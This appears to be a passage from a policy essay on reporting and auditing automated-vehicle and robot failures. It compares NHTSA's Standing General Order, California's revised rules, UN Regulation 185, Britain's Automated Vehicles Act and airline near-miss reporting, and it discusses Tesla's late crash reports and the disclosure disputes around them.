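A mock investigation can show whether people can use the record. To measure how much it helps, some teams would have to investigate the same accident without it. The organisers also choose the accident, so they can make sure the recorder stores the signals that matter, whereas a real accident may depend on a signal that nobody thought to log.

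From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machines, including robots, to log interventions in their software and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", a term aimed at machine learning, must also record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. Manufacturers could dispute whether this second requirement covers a policy that learned in a simulator and stopped learning before the robot was sold.

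The version log would help an auditor work out whether an error began with an update. But the regulation requires both logs only so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies, after making a reasoned request. It doesn't give an injured worker or an outside researcher a right to see them.

It also sets no sampling rate and doesn't require raw sensor data. Suppose a warehouse robot's safety scanner sweeps at ankle height and misses a shelf that sticks out at chest height. The robot drives into the shelf, and its log of safety decisions shows a clear path until the impact. Without a camera image, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the scanner missed the shelf or the shelf fell in front of the robot just before the collision.

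## Rules that make companies report failures

A regulator can ask for a recording only after learning that something went wrong. In the United States, the main rule requiring companies to report automated-car failures to the government is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible.

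### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the companies it names, currently 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for instance if it swerves and makes two other vehicles collide. The company has to report the crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

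The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist being hit. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. The company must report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month. Both deadlines run from when the company receives "notice", which means information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, verified or not.

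The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. If a less serious crash causes no more than $1,000 of damage, companies now have to report it only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319.

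The threshold makes some sense if the goal is to find driving errors. In most of the incidents on Uber's list before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car, and such reports mainly show how other people drive. But an automated car that brakes for no reason may also be hit lightly from behind, and NHTSA will no longer hear about it if the dent is cheap to repair.

### Violations that nobody has to report

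The definition of a crash leaves out many of the errors in the Waymo cases.

| Event involving an automated driving system | Does the order require a report? |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | Yes, within five days |
| The car damages a gate | Yes, the following month |
| Another driver causes $600 of damage to the parked car | No, if nobody is hurt |
| The car passes a stopped school bus and hits nothing | No |
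| The car drives between cones into a closed lane and hits nothing | No |
| The car misses a pedestrian by half a metre | No |

Companies also don't have to report when a car blocks an ambulance, although the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix this problem, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

NHTSA can still investigate such events, and a separate law requires a company to report any safety defect it finds. Until the company recognises the defect, though, the agency depends on other people to notice it. In an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, breaks traffic laws, NHTSA counted 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the order, so more than four fifths of its leads came from outside the order. In September 2026 someone asked the agency to investigate Tesla's robotaxis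 for speeding in school zones and supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes.

The companies already had some of this evidence. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla workers who labeled video from customers' cars described near misses with children and a car passing a school bus that had its stop arm out. These workers were reviewing recordings, as an auditor would, but the order did not require Tesla to report what they saw.

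NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because that "would increase the reporting burden". This objection is strong if every near miss needs its own report. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, and Cruise's records contained about 220 conflicts with pedestrians for every collision. If that ratio held for all crashes, companies would have to file about 1.2 million near-miss reports a year. At the two hours NHTSA allows for each report, this would take about 2.4 million hours.

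A monthly table would take far less work. Each company could state how many stopped school buses, closed lanes and emergency vehicles its cars met, how many they handled wrongly, and how it searched for the errors. The account of the search matters because a company that hardly searched could report zero errors even if its cars had made many. NHTSA expects reports from 67 companies that make or run automated driving systems. At ten hours per table, they would spend about 8,000 hours a year in total, less than half the hours the order already requires. The agency could then ask for recordings wherever the error rate looked high.

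### Tesla's late crash reports

Companies can report a crash late even when it clearly falls under the order. NHTSA noticed that many of Tesla's reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. According to NHTSA (2025), the order in force at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), on 19 August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

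Whether Tesla broke the rule depends on when it had notice of the crashes. NHTSA listed more than 100 reports in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It also asked for a history of system outages, because early information suggested that faulty communication hardware in some cars might have kept data from reaching the company. Finally, it asked why Tesla had not reported a fatal crash described in a British newspaper.

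If Tesla's explanation is right, the company may have met its legal deadlines, but its engineers would have lacked the crash data for months. A slow legal department would do less harm to the search for errors, because the engineers could still study the recordings. A separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility suggests a wider problem. NHTSA wrote in that case that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented uniform identification of crashes and could have led to under-reporting.

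Tesla's answer was due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA has apparently published no finding or penalty since then, so the inquiry's outcome is still unknown more than a year after it opened. The order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A hundred reports, each 50 days late, would reach that maximum. Reports filed on time can also mislead, as Cruise's incomplete account of the San Francisco dragging did.

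### How mileage changes the count

Readers of crash reports also need to know how far the cars drove, because the number of crashes can stay the same while the rate per mile falls. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage, but California requires companies that test driverless cars to report both collisions and miles driven.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses California's mileage data to reinterpret 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news stories. Over the four years with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, but the rate fell each month by 0.023 incidents per million miles, or about 1.1 per million miles over the four years. The paper concludes that the number of incidents is explained by growing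 use rather than growing danger.

That conclusion is plausible, but these numbers don't support it well. The fall has a p-value of 0.274, so if the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. The list also includes Teslas with a human driver in charge, whose miles don't count towards California's total. The study does show why a flat count can't settle whether cars are getting safer.

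In the paper's comparison, the news-based database never has more than four incidents in a month, while California's mandatory reports show up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series is only 0.123, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for slow reporting doesn't raise it above 0.2. Incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database. Anyone using news coverage to spot a faulty software release would therefore have had a small, late and unrepresentative sample.

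Mileage alone would not have exposed the errors in the Waymo cases either, because finding those takes a count of encounters with each hazard.

### Rules that reach beyond crashes

California's rules go furthest of the American ones described here. Its motor vehicle department approved revised regulations on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation, according to the trucking news site CDLLife (2026). This power took effect on 1 July. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, and the department can demand further information, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

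Under such a rule, a car that passed a school bus would generate an official record even if it hit nothing. But an officer would have to see it, and there is rarely an officer behind a school bus. The notices will probably work best for errors that cars make often and in busy places.

The UN's automated-driving regulation, No. 185, requires a data recorder and obliges the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles after sale and report safety-relevant events to the authority that approved them. These events don't have to be crashes, so a manufacturer that sees its cars repeatedly misjudge something could have to report it before anyone gets hurt. However, an error that the manufacturer hasn't recognised won't be in its report. The regulation was adopted in June, and governments have six months to object under the UN agreement behind it, so it should take effect in early 2027. The United States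 is not a party to that agreement.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving self-driving cars and demand evidence from companies. They look for what went wrong and try to reduce the risk of it happening again, but the Act does not let them assign blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information. An inspector can compare companies and look for a cause that one company's engineers missed, but an investigation starts after an incident becomes known. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

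| Rule | What it covers besides crashes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Nothing | In force until April 2028, unless NHTSA changes it |
| California's revised regulations | Moving violations that police observe | Approved in April; police notices since 1 July |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety-relevant events found by the manufacturer's monitoring | Adopted in June; should take effect in early 2027 |
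| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Investigations that don't assign blame | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |

Federal rules in the United States may also change. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and says the public could then comment on its scope. The White House budget office (OMB) lists another proposal in its online regulatory agenda, which would have NHTSA choose measures to "predict and to track safety outcomes" of automated cars. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how these cars behave on the road. None of these plans yet requires companies to report near misses.

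### The airline model

People who want companies to share near misses often point to airlines, which review data from ordinary flights. After a flight, the airline downloads the data, and software checks it against set limits on measures such as speed, height and descent rate. Analysts look at the flights that exceeded a limit and may ask the crew what happened, usually through a trusted go-between who keeps the pilots' names from management. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

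This kind of review finds errors that accident reports would miss. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's figures, airline crews fly roughly 3 to 4% of approaches outside the limits for a stable approach, for instance too fast or too high. The rules require them to break off and try again, but in about 97% of these cases they land anyway. Nearly all of these landings end safely, so studying only accidents could not have revealed how common the habit was.

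Protected reports from people add information that flight data can't show. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who send one promptly can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that didn't cause an accident.

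It is hard to say how many lives this reporting has saved. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer, but aircraft, warning systems and training improved over the same decades. Collecting records of near misses also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter route had not been moved before the crash, despite existing records of near misses there. In those records, the NTSB later found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter were within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

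The aviation model would be harder to apply to driverless cars, partly because repairs transfer between companies less well than knowledge of which situations to test. Airlines fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so one airline's discovery often applies directly to its competitors' aircraft. Waymo's fault in predicting what a school bus would do was in its own software, so a competitor could not have fixed its cars by reading about it. The competitor could still have learned to test its cars in situations where they seem to block a stopped bus.

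A bigger obstacle is that reports about driverless taxis are hard to keep anonymous. Removing an airline's name from a report protects its identity because dozens of airlines could have filed it. But if only one company runs driverless taxis in a city, a report from that city identifies the company. These companies also compete partly on safety, so each has a reason not to give its rivals a list of its near misses.

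Protection from punishment is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who reports a mistake helps others avoid it, and the airline can retrain that pilot. A driverless-car company decides whether thousands of cars keep running with a known fault, and NHTSA needs evidence of the fault to force a recall. It would make more sense to protect the people who see the errors. Safety drivers, remote workers and video labellers could report them confidentially to an independent body, and their employer would get no immunity. Robbie Miller, who warned Uber's managers before the Tempe crash, could have reported to such a body, and so could the Tesla labellers.

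### Who should see the reports

Every month, NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under the order, but companies can ask it to hide the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Senator Markey's office writes that Tesla is the only company that regularly hides such details. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road rarely do. In its survey of 2,228 American adults, 89% wanted companies to be required to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

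The software version matters most for an outside audit, because without it auditors can't compare releases. A company may have good reasons to keep its internal software names secret, but it could publish a neutral code for each release, which would reveal very little to competitors.

Carmakers mainly object that the published counts mislead. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, says that the data have limited use because NHTSA doesn't adjust them for the number of vehicles or miles. That is correct, but it is also a reason to publish the mileage, as the senators asked. NHTSA replied to similar requests that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" and not a scorecard, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But NHTSA would also need mileage to tell whether a rising count is an early warning or only reflects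 more driving.

The reports also contain errors. NHTSA notes that companies have sometimes classed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. A comparison of the two kinds of system using the earlier data could therefore be wrong even with perfect mileage figures.

The Alliance also wants to drop Level 2 systems from the order because they are now available in about half of new cars. Carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to see whether it counts, and the industry received about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. It is unclear whether NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report includes the work of checking crashes that turn out not to count. But dropping Level 2 would remove about 40% of the reports that NHTSA expects, and the agency says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The order covers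 crashes in which the system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact, and the Alliance would shorten that to five seconds. If a car drifted towards a barrier and its driver took over eight seconds before hitting it, the crash would no longer have to be reported.

A more troubling argument against disclosure is that it can discourage companies from recording failures. Suppose two fleets each have 100 reportable crashes, and one company's monitoring finds 90 of them while the other's finds 50. The company with better monitoring looks almost twice as dangerous in the public data, so its managers may question whether that monitoring is worth the money.

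A company whose cars don't send it crash data can also report a crash weeks after it happens without missing the deadline. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. It learned of one death from social media two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators called a month after the crash. The deadline starts when the company learns of a crash, so Ford could meet it both times.

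Consumer Reports proposes that a company able to receive data or monitor its cars should have a duty to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. Companies therefore can't ignore a news story, but they can still avoid looking for incidents. Keeping their reports secret wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid looking, since a company that fears a recall has reason to know less even if only the regulator reads its reports. A duty to look would remove it, particularly if NHTSA checked the companies' counts against police records and cameras that the companies don't control.
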